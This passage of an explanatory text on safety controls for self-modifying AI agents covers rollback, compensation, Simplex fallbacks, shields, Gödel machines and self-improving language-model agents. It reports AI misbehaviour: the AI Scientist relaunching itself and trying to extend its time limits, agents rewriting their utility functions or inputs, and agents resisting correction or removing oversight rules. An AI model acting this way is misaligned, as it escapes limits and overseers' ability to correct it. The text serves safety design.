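1. **Prepare.** The agent's changes go into a separate copy of the files. The agent sees the changed copy, while everybody else still sees the original. Outgoing messages wait in an outbox.
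2. **Validate.** The system checks all the changes and messages together, including which earlier results each message draws on.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check succeeds, the changes become real and the messages go out. If it fails, the system discards both.

A maintenance agent could run its whole clean-up this way. The check would show that the script is about to delete 4,000 files, including one that starts the agent, while they are all still on the disk. However, the separate copy takes up space, and the clean-up frees none until the commit, so the operator can't wait until the disk is almost full to start it.

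Chen and colleagues tested recovery from five prepared failures, three times each. After a rollback, the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. The rollback itself took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Restoring the files with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences and never allowed the work to resume. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials, but failed when the agent had changed file permissions, which Git does not fully record.

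In another test, Cordon also stopped all 45 harmful tasks, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is only weak evidence of how it handles other risks. When a person approved every request, the mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval. When the person rejected risky steps, it fell to 23.6 seconds, mostly because rejected tasks ended early.

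### Compensation

A separate copy can't contain changes that must take effect outside the server before the task is complete, so for these the system keeps a log and works backwards through it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) records every tool call before it runs and adds the result afterwards. If a later step fails, the system looks up the compensating action for each recorded call, fills in the details from the log and runs it. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a similar system in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken.

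The system should undo an agent's actions in reverse order. Suppose the maintenance agent stops the report program, moves its folder to another disk and changes a setting to point to the new location, but then the program won't start. The system should first restore the setting, then move the folder back and finally start the program. If it started the program first, the program would run without its folder in place.

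Somebody has to write these compensating actions, and some will be missing. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* assumes that a tool without one has no side effects, which is dangerous because the action may simply have been forgotten. Waghmare and Sufi instead put unrecognised calls in the most severe class. This default is safer, though it will produce more unnecessary questions.

Final actions have no compensating action, so a system can only postpone them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The agent can cancel the bookings, perhaps for a fee, but it can't take back the email. The paper's system therefore makes the bookings immediately and holds the email until they have all succeeded.

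The system was tested on customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, far more than in ordinary use. It completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted changes behind, while compensation alone and five other methods managed between 0% and 7%. Replaying the work from a checkpoint did about as well as the full system, with 16 of 30, so the case for the more complicated design depends on how it handles final actions, which can't be undone. In a separate test, the full system held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have. This works only if someone has labelled the email tool as final in advance.

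A lost confirmation can defeat any of these methods. Suppose the maintenance agent orders extra storage and the order goes through, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent sees an error, tries again and rents the storage twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault on 12 tasks. Without the fault, agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials. When a confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials where they had shown they could do the task. Agents that simply retried duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. The main study used two small Llama models, but commercial models showed the same gap.

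The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the server ignore a second request with the same label. On the three tasks where the server supported these keys, agents that used them recovered every time and duplicated nothing. Where the server doesn't support them, the agent should check whether the first request succeeded before repeating it.

### What restoring cannot restore

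Restoring a checkpoint does not undo a sent message, a payment or a data leak. A refund may return the money, but it is a new transaction that depends on someone else's cooperation. If an outsider has read a password file and the operator has since changed the passwords, restoring the server to its state before the change makes it accept the leaked passwords again.

The 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* describes attacks that exploit this weakness. Restoring an agent can bring back a permission that should have expired, or make the agent repeat an action that has already taken effect. An agent restored to a point before it sent an email won't remember sending it and may send it again. The record of final actions therefore has to be kept outside the checkpoint, so that a restore does not erase it.

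Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy other people's work, since on a busy server somebody will nearly always have changed something since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi had a simulated colleague edit a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the whole file removed both changes. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work when the two had edited separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to settle.

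The operator should rehearse a restore before the agent starts work. At Replit, the rollback worked even though the agent had said it was impossible, but attempts to reverse Gemini CLI's file moves failed. The rehearsal can also show whether a checkpoint reverts changes the agent makes to its own code, provided the agent cannot access the program that does the restoring.

### The Simplex architecture

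The operator can arrange for another program to take control before damage happens. The Simplex architecture, which engineers have used for aircraft and pacemakers, combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified fallback. A decision module monitors the system and switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

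*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system admissible forever. An aircraft diving ten metres above a mountain is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because no fallback can prevent the crash. The decision module must therefore switch to the fallback while the system is still recoverable, with a margin for whatever could change before the next check.

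Suppose the server's database fails if free space drops below 2 GB. The fallback is a script that stops the maintenance agent and then pauses every program that writes large files, which takes up to 4 minutes. The other programs write at most 0.5 GB a minute, and the agent's own commands at most 1 GB a minute. The fallback may therefore lose 4 × 0.5 = 2 GB while it works, so states with at least 4 GB free are recoverable. If the decision module checks once a minute, free space can fall by another 1.5 GB between checks. It should switch whenever

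free space < 2 + 2 + 1.5 = 5.5 GB.

This works without anyone having to foresee what the agent will do, whether it fills the disk with temporary files, starts a faulty backup or does nothing at all. But the guarantee depends completely on the two maximum rates. If a colleague copies a database onto the server at 3 GB a minute, the disk can go from safe to past saving between two checks.

The decision module also needs a rule for handing control back. If it handed control back as soon as free space reached 5.5 GB, control might switch back and forth every minute. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the fallback keeps control for a minimum time so that the system settles before the switch back.

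Verifying the fallback can itself be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace a proof made in advance. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

None of this helps if the fallback can't run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee fails if an operating system fault crashes the fallback or the decision module. In *S3A* (2012), the fallback and the decision module run on separate hardware from the untrusted controller. The maintenance agent's decision module should also run on a second machine, where the agent's delete command can't reach it.

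### Shielding

Simplex suits quantities that change at a limited speed, such as height or free space. But a single command can destroy an encryption key, and no fallback can then restore it. A shield covers this case by checking each action before it takes effect and blocking any that could lead to an unsafe state, while the agent stays in control. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method to reinforcement learning in 2017.

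To build a shield, a designer needs a list of unsafe states and a model of all the states each action could lead to. A program adds any state where every available action could lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a listed state.

For example, suppose the agent must always keep at least one copy of the key. At each step it can add a copy, delete one or do nothing, and then at most one disk may fail, destroying a copy. If the agent has one copy, it must make another, because doing nothing could lose the key. If it has two, it may leave them alone, but it needs at least three before it may delete one. If only the deletion itself were checked, it would be allowed with two copies, because one would remain.

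The result depends on the model as much as Simplex does. If two disks could fail between steps, the list would grow to include every state, and no shield could guarantee the key's survival. If the model omits that two of the copies are on the same disk, the shield will allow a deletion it should block.

No model will cover a whole server, but a builder can still make shields for a few important items, such as the key, the agent's start-up program and the stop mechanism. Sandbox permissions or a Cordon-style check can stop a new script from changing those items by a route the model doesn't include.

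### How a safe mode destroyed a satellite

On 26 March 2016, about five weeks after launch, the Japanese space agency JAXA lost its X-ray satellite Hitomi. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from radio data and simulations. It describes the mechanism as presumed because the satellite was out of contact at the decisive moments.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, which have a small error that builds up over time. The software estimated this error by comparing their readings with those of a star tracker, a camera that determines the satellite's orientation from the stars. After the satellite turned towards a new target, the star tracker stopped providing data while the error estimate was temporarily high. The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not.

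To stop this imaginary rotation, the software sped up a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite the other way. This started a real rotation of about one turn every 17 hours. The star tracker then began to give correct readings again. But to guard against noise, the designers had set the software to reject any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree, so it rejected all of them.

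The rotation slowly turned the solar panels away from the Sun. Hitomi had a Sun sensor that could have detected this, but the designers had not used it in the decision to enter safe mode. The sensor's accurate field of view was narrower than the range of normal orientations, and they wanted to avoid unnecessary safe modes that would interrupt observations. The decision relied on the same faulty estimate that was causing the rotation.

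After about six hours, the wheels approached the limit of what they could absorb, and the satellite switched to a safe mode that was meant to stop the rotation and find the Sun using its thrusters. Operators had uploaded new thruster settings four weeks earlier. The person who prepared them did not know that some negative numbers had to be entered as positive ones, and nobody tested the settings in the simulator. The thrusters fired the wrong way and spun the satellite faster. Within about half an hour, its solar panels broke off, probably along with the boom that carried some of its instruments.

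The false reading alone would have done no harm, because the satellite would have stayed still without a correction. The satellite would probably have survived the slow rotation too if the safe mode had worked. Each protective measure acted on the satellite, and protective actions can have side effects like any others.

An operator should therefore analyze the fallback controller's commands in the same way as the agent's own. Suppose a disk on the server briefly disconnects and the decision module reads its free space as zero. The fallback then pauses every program that writes large files, including a half-finished backup. A second measurement from a different source would catch the false reading, as Hitomi's Sun sensor could have done. The operator should also test the fallback after every change to its settings, on a copy of the server with the same settings as the live one.

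An independent check brings more false alarms, and JAXA's designers, who decided against one, would have risked losing observing time by including it. Server operators will also be tempted to make the automatic takeover less sensitive. They can resist more easily if false alarms do little harm, which is a good reason to build the fallback from reversible actions, such as pausing a program instead of killing it.

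## Deciding which changes an agent may make to itself

Hitomi's operators uploaded the faulty thruster settings four weeks before the satellite used them, and the error did no harm until then. An agent that modifies itself can make the same kind of mistake, because a change to its code, memory, tools or policy affects every later decision, and the damage may come long after the change. If the maintenance agent rewrites its rule for choosing which files to delete, a person or program has to decide whether the new rule may replace the old one. Researchers disagree about whether to base that decision on a proof made beforehand or on results observed afterwards.

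### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes an agent, first proposed in 2003, that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The agent runs two programs side by side. One does the agent's job, such as freeing disk space, and the other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are useful. The agent may rewrite either program.

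Its proofs start from axioms, which are statements the designer supplies and the machine takes as true. Apart from the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own initial code
- the environment, as far as the designer knows it, possibly in the form of probabilities
- the rewards and costs, including the cost of computing
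- the utility *u*, usually the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

A rewrite then takes three steps:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the code.
2. It looks for a proof of the target theorem, which compares two futures from a time *t*: *u*(run the candidate at *t*) > *u*(keep the present code at *t* and go on searching).
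3. If it finds a proof before time *t* arrives, the machine waits until *t* and runs the candidate.

The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, a valid inference or an observed fact about the machine's memory, so it can't insert a false step. It doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. Suppose the maintenance agent has a million steps left and spends 20 of every 100 on listing files. A rewrite that halves this time takes 50 steps to install and saves about 100,000. The machine only has to prove that the rewrite saves more steps than it takes to install.

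The target theorem compares switching to the candidate with keeping the present code, which would go on searching. The present code's utility therefore already includes any better rewrite it might find later, and this keeps the machine from accepting a mediocre rewrite when waiting for a better one would have higher utility. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility. He uses the same argument to answer the worry that a harmless first rewrite might lead to a destructive second one, since the proof has to cover everything the new code would do, including its later changes to itself.

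A Gödel machine also avoids part of the anvil problem. Its axioms describe its hardware and code, so it can prove that a command would overwrite its own program. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that dies when it runs out of petrol or falls off a cliff. The robot would reject a rewrite that took it over the cliff if its axioms let it predict the fall.

Finding the proofs may take a very long time. The initial searcher tests short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time equal to its probability. If it builds these programs from ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Even if that program needed only one step, the searcher would take about 10²⁰ steps to reach it, or some 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. A designer can start the machine with a better searcher, and the machine can improve its searcher itself, but the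 first improvement also needs a proof.

### What a proof leaves open

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another, but consistent axioms can still be false. For example, a designer might include the axiom that every file in a cache folder has a copy elsewhere. The maintenance agent could then prove that emptying these folders without looking inside would save time. If one of them holds the only copy of the agent's login, the agent will lock itself out even though its proof was valid.

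Bas Steunebrink, who has worked with Schmidhuber on self-improving systems, thinks designers can't avoid such errors. *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) reports his argument that nobody can describe the environment in all its complexity or foresee which environments an agent will find itself in. A designer could choose weaker axioms, such as "a cache folder may contain anything". These are more likely to be true, but fewer rewrites will have a proof.

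Under any given axioms, some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine will ignore rewrites whose value it can't prove. This is the safer kind of error, since the agent keeps code that already works. He adds that people can't do much either where no proof exists. That seems too hasty, because engineers routinely accept changes based on tests.

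A more awkward problem arises when the new code will also rely on proofs. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes a file only if it can prove from its axioms T that the deletion is safe, and wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's deletions one by one, because they depend on files that don't exist yet. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will delete a file only if T proves the deletion safe.
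2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore the successor's deletions will be safe.

The agent can't prove step 2. The logician Martin Löb showed in a 1955 paper that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. The agent can therefore guarantee that a conclusion the successor proves is true only if it could have proved that conclusion itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty for self-modifying agents in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

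An agent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms if its own axioms are strong enough to prove the weaker ones reliable. That successor can then only approve a successor whose axioms are weaker still, so an agent that starts ten levels above the weakest axioms can replace itself only ten times.

Schmidhuber's theorem is consistent with this obstacle, because it covers only the rewrites a Gödel machine accepts and doesn't imply that the machine will find any. The obstacle suggests that proofs may be missing for the most interesting rewrites, the ones that change how the machine reasons. It matters less for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the successor's reasoning. For example, if the operating system prevents the agent's account from deleting the encryption key, no successor using that account can delete the key, whatever logic it follows.

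Current agents named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, judge changes to their own code by test results instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) presents self-editing coding agents as an approximation of Schmidhuber's design.

### Undoing changes that do not pay

Nearly a decade before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had worked on an agent that makes changes without any proof and later undoes the ones that don't pay. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, set out the rule. Before the agent changes part of its policy, it saves the old version on a stack, a pile from which it always removes the newest item first. From time to time it reviews its changes:

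1. It calculates its reward per step since the last review that is still on the stack, and compares this with its reward per step since the review before that, or since the start if there was none.
2. If the more recent figure is higher, the changes stay. The agent puts a new marker on the stack with the current time and total reward.
3. Otherwise it restores the policy it had at the last review, removes that marker and repeats the comparison with the next one down.

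Suppose the maintenance agent changed itself after reviews at steps 40 and 80. Its total reward was 5 at step 40 and 17 at step 80, and it is 20 now, at step 100.

| Counting from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Step 40 | 15 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Step 80 | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |

The agent undoes the change at step 80, because 0.15 is less than 0.25. It then compares 0.25 with 0.20 and keeps the change at step 40. After every review, the surviving changes satisfy the success-story criterion

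R(*t*)/*t* < [R(*t*) − R(*t*₁)]/(*t* − *t*₁) < [R(*t*) − R(*t*₂)]/(*t* − *t*₂) < …,

where R(*t*) is the total reward up to now and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times of the surviving reviews, oldest first.

A change must beat the average rate since the previous change as well as the lifetime average. If the agent had earned 5 since step 80 instead of 3, the rates would be 0.22 from the start, 0.283 from step 40 and 0.25 from step 80. The agent would still have to undo the change at step 80, because 0.25 is below 0.283. An early change also gets credit or blame for everything that follows it. With the original 3, the change at step 40 had brought 0.30 per step by step 80, and the bad change then pulled that figure down to 0.25. The rule works this way because an early change may be useful mainly for the later changes it makes possible. The time the agent spends on learning counts too, so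 a slow method of improvement has to raise earnings enough to make up for the time it takes.

In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) summarises a 1997 test that placed two agents in a world with two doors and two keys. The first agent to reach the southeast won 5 points and the other won 3. Schmidhuber reports that agents of this kind solved a complex task by self-modification alone, in an environment with far more states than most in the literature at the time.

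The agent is not allowed to rewrite the part that reviews and undoes its changes. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) describes an early version in which this part runs after every instruction, except while the agent is executing a self-modification program. The program itself determines where it ends. In the 1997 version, the policy can influence when reviews take place. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) counts this as an advantage, because the agent can learn to wait until it has reliable figures. But a bad change could also postpone its own review, so an operator should set a maximum interval between reviews.

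The algorithm judges each change by a single stretch of history, with no comparison group. If the maintenance agent makes a good change to its rule on a Friday and few programs write files over the weekend, its reward will fall and it will undo the change. A bad change made just before a busy week may survive. Schmidhuber and colleagues state this assumption and don't promise that the agent will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed.

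Undoing a change to the agent's policy does not undo the effects the change had on the world. Schmidhuber writes that "life is one-way", since in general nobody can reset the environment. If the agent removes the rule that made it delete the encryption key, the key is still gone, though the operator might be able to restore it from a checkpoint made before the deletion. Schmidhuber and colleagues also keep the probability of every instruction above zero, so that the agent never stops trying new changes. If one of those instructions can wipe the disk, the agent will almost certainly execute it eventually.

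### Small changes on trial

Steunebrink proposes limiting the size of each change as well. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, call this approach experience-based AI. They object that most research asks only whether an agent can show that a given change is safe, and leaves out where the agent gets its proposals. They also doubt the value of a perfect proof about a flawed utility function, since the system would then perfect itself in pursuit of the wrong thing. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, lists five properties that every self-modification should have. For the maintenance agent they might look like this:

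- **Fine-grained:** the agent adds one small piece of knowledge, such as "files ending in .tmp are rubbish after a day".
- **Additive:** the new piece joins the existing knowledge and overwrites nothing.
- **Tentative:** it has little influence on decisions at first.
- **Rated over time:** its rating rises when experience confirms it and falls when a program turns out to need such a file.
- **Revertible:** the agent can remove it again.

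The agent gradually adopts the changes that experience confirms and drops the rest. It also simulates an action before committing to it. Steunebrink describes the result as a "backward-looking" proof of improvement, because the evidence comes after the change. Rating each piece separately should make it easier to find the one that caused a failure, which is hard to do from the agent's reward per step.

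His example of a working system is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes how an AERA system starts from a small "seed" of code that its designers write. It then builds models of its environment and of itself, adding components as it learns and discounting those that perform poorly. Its motors and other devices have to report which command they actually carried out, so the system can recognise a failing part.

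The designers bar the system from rewriting some of its parts. In particular, it can't change how it manages its motivations, because it might then escape the constraints they imposed. This restriction is sensible, but a change in the agent's beliefs can still make a constraint ineffective. Suppose the maintenance agent has a fixed constraint never to delete the last copy of a key, and learns from a few harmless cases that files of a certain type are certificates that anyone can reissue. If one of those files is the last copy of a key, the unchanged constraint won't stop the agent from deleting it, because the agent believes it is a certificate. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* also concedes that careful programming can't stop a system from getting around its built-in drives by operating on its own hardware.

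The AERA prototype learned to talk with people in real time, using several channels of communication at once, by observing others do it. This shows that a system can grow a complicated skill from a small seed, but it provides little evidence about dangerous changes, because a mistake in conversation seldom destroys the system.

Two of AERA's design choices would also worry the operator of a server. Nivel and colleagues intend it only for missions that don't require strictly repeatable behaviour, since it may respond differently when the same situation recurs. Past tests are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave now. They also want a system that no outside operator can control directly, and that weighs instructions against its own knowledge, as a person would. That may suit a conversation partner, but it doesn't suit an agent that has to obey a stop command.

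### Safety through teaching

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argue that the makers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle environments its designers did not foresee, can try to shape what it becomes by controlling its experience. They argue that such a system's behaviour depends on what it has learned as much as on its design, so nobody could predict its long-run behaviour, even with the full source code. In their view, this makes a mathematical guarantee of its safety impossible.

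Instead they would have teachers raise the system. A new system knows little and has few resources, so it is relatively harmless, and its teachers can choose what it learns. It is unlikely to use skills it has never practised. The teachers can watch for signs that it is acquiring dangerous knowledge or improving too fast, and let it develop only as far as they are comfortable with. Steunebrink adds that the system's ethical constraints must become stable before it can stop anyone from pressing the off switch. He would test its understanding of those constraints under pressure many times along the way, and he puts more of the responsibility on its teachers than on its programmers.

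Any builder would do well to watch an agent closely while its mistakes still do little harm. But the argument against guarantees goes too far, because a filter on the agent's deletions works the same way whatever the agent has learned.

The claim that every practical AGI will begin as a harmless baby also looks wrong now. A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written about computers before anyone gives it a job, so a maintenance agent built on one can write the command to wipe a disk on its first day. Its teachers can still start it on a test server with few permissions, but these restrictions make it harmless only by limiting what it can reach.

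### Rare harm and unknown environments

Experience is least reliable for judging changes whose harm is rare or fatal. Suppose a new deletion rule saves the maintenance agent one minute per run but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the encryption key, which would again lose 120,000 minutes of work. The expected loss is 120,000 ÷ 10,000 = 12 minutes per run, far more than the minute saved. Yet the chance that nothing goes wrong in 1,000 runs is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the success-story algorithm would measure faster reward and keep the rule, and experience-based AI would raise the rule's rating. Otherwise, both would learn that the rule was bad only after the key was destroyed, and if the harm destroyed the agent too, they would learn nothing.

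The rule is worth having only if the risk is below 1 in 120,000. To be 95% sure of that from experience alone, the agent would need about 360,000 runs without an accident, which would take nearly ten years at 100 runs a day.

Schmidhuber gives a related argument for relying on proof rather than testing. Fully testing a policy meant for the agent's whole life would take that whole life, so the agent could test only one. Checking a proof is usually quick once the agent has found it.

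A builder can shorten the trial by running copies. A thousand test servers would complete 360,000 runs in less than four days, and an accident on one of them would do little harm. But if the builder doesn't know that a backup program on the real server moves keys into the cache folder at night, the test servers won't reproduce this. A test server, like a set of axioms, describes the environment and can leave out the same things. Steunebrink's objection to proof therefore also applies to any trial in a safe environment.

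The objection is strongest against proofs that a change is good in all respects. A proof that a change can't touch the key needs only a few assumptions, mostly about the operating system's permissions, and a builder can check those. Trial is a good way to find out whether a rule saves time, because every run shows the result and a mistake wastes only minutes. The maintenance agent should therefore need proof, or an enforced limit, for any change that could have irreversible effects, and the rest can be settled by trial. The program that approves changes should be among the things the agent may not change.

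### When an agent will keep its goals

An approval rule is easier to enforce if the agent has no incentive to get around it. Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems protect their goals, which suggests that an agent would avoid harmful changes without being told to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests this mathematically and finds that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

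They count any change to the agent's future behaviour as self-modification, even an accidental one, such as when a Mars rover hits a rock that damages its computer. In their main example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent can then score perfectly without making the good chess moves its designer wanted.

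The maintenance agent might find a similar command. Suppose it again earns 0.8 per step, now for freeing disk space, with a discount factor of 0.9, so its discounted future reward is 8. If it made its score a constant 1, it would stop freeing space, because every action would score the same.

| Type of agent | Scores the future with | Expects to act later by | Value if it keeps its score | Value if it replaces it |
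|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new score | Either policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present score | The present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present score | The changed policy | 8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself because it assumes that it will go on working as before, so it may ruin itself for no reason. Everitt and colleagues note that agents whose designers treat them as separate from their environment are typically of this type, and AIXI, from the anvil example, is one of them. Only the realistic agent keeps its score. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy will choose equally good actions, as measured by the original utility function. The agent needs no penalty for modifying itself, so it remains free to make harmless changes, such as switching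 to a faster program that behaves the same way.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but the rover did not have that knowledge about the rock. The proof also covers changes to the utility function but not to the agent's inputs. The maintenance agent could keep its utility function unchanged and still edit the file that reports free disk space, just as an agent with a delusion box alters its own inputs.

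An agent's tendency to keep its goals also has drawbacks. If the designers chose the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant it to learn its values over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers its expected reward. Similarly, the maintenance agent might delete the rule that makes it ask a mentor, if it expects to lose more from the delay than it gains from the answers. The Gödel machine shares these problems because it accepts a new utility function only if the change is useful according to the old one.

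### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues' guarantee applies to agents that always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined four ways a real agent may fall short of that: making slightly suboptimal choices, having a slightly wrong utility function, holding slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discounting the future too heavily. They found that self-modification can cause exponentially growing damage only when the agent makes suboptimal choices.

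Suppose the agent's choices can cost it up to ε of its discounted total reward, measured from the start. A loss of δ that begins *t* − 1 steps later has a present value of only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent may therefore accept a change that causes this loss as long as γᵗ⁻¹ × δ is no more than ε. At step *t* the loss can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is everything the agent could earn from then on, if the reward is at most 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. With ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows like this:

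| Steps since the start | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 800 | 31 |
| 917 | 100 |

An error of one ten-thousandth at the start can therefore lead to total failure after 917 steps. With heavier discounting (γ = 0.9) and the same ε, the agent can fail completely after 66 steps.

The other flaws don't grow in this way, because the agent still makes the best choices according to its own knowledge and won't modify itself into something it considers worse. The losses can still be large. With γ = 0.99, an agent can lose up to 2 out of 100 from an error of 0.01 in the utility of each step. For an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, the upper bound on the loss is 99.5, and Tětek and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is at least half of that. The agent can lose this much without modifying itself.

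Tětek and colleagues stress that an actual agent may do better than these worst cases, which assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no operator corrects it. The operator can restrict which changes the agent makes and when, and can correct it, at least while it runs on the operator's server.

Operators can make a similar mistake if they compare each version of an agent only with the one before. Suppose the operator of the maintenance agent accepts any change that lowers its score on a safety test by no more than 1%. Each approval looks reasonable, but after 100 such changes the score may have fallen to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. If the operator instead compares every version with the first, the 1% limit applies to the combined effect of all the changes.

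## What happened when language-model agents rewrote themselves

Since about 2023, developers have been building agents that rewrite themselves without the proofs that Schmidhuber wanted. A language model writes the change, the new version attempts some test tasks, and whether it gets used depends on the results.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on self-improvement, 74% of them from 2026. It defines an agent's harness as everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the written instructions (prompts), the tools, the stored memories and the code that connects them. The harness consists of ordinary files, so an agent with a file editor can change it. The maintenance agent's harness would include the instruction to ask before deleting keys, the script that finds old files and the notes about which caches refill themselves.

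Some systems also rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is a code-improving program that developers run on its own code. Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a single program that solves tasks and rewrites its own logic.

Systems like these usually don't change the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training), because retraining a large model is expensive. They usually don't change the sandbox or the evaluator that scores the new version either. Chen, Wang and Qu found few systems that rewrite their own evaluator without anyone reviewing the result.

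### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024, proposes ideas in machine learning, edits a starter program to test them and writes up the results as a paper. In one run, it added a command to the experiment file that launched the file again, so the number of running programs grew until somebody stopped them by hand. In another, it saved a checkpoint after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of disk space. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

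The makers said they had run the system with very little sandboxing. They recommended a container, restricted internet access and a limit on storage. A container that also caps the number of running programs would have stopped the endless relaunching. They also reported a benefit of the missing restrictions. They had forgotten to create a results folder for one set of experiments, and the system noticed the error and fixed it.

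These are anecdotes, with no count of how many runs went wrong. The AI Scientist was also editing its experiments, not the code that ran it, so the anecdotes are better evidence of what an agent may do with a limit it can edit than of what happens when it rewrites itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system whose agents do edit their own code. They tested the agents on coding tasks because rewriting an agent is also a coding task, so a higher score should mean better self-edits. The tasks of earlier systems such as Gödel Agent, they object, don't always call for the skills that self-modification needs. Their system starts with one simple agent and repeats five steps:

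1. It picks a parent from an archive of past agents.
2. A language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. The score matters when the system picks the next parent. An agent that solves a share *s* of its tasks and already has *c* children gets the weight

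1/(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) ÷ (1 + *c*).

An agent with a score of 50% and ten children has a weight of 0.045, about the same as an agent with a score of 20% and no children (0.047). This gives weak agents a chance to produce better descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file. They had also learned to try several solutions and have a model choose between them.

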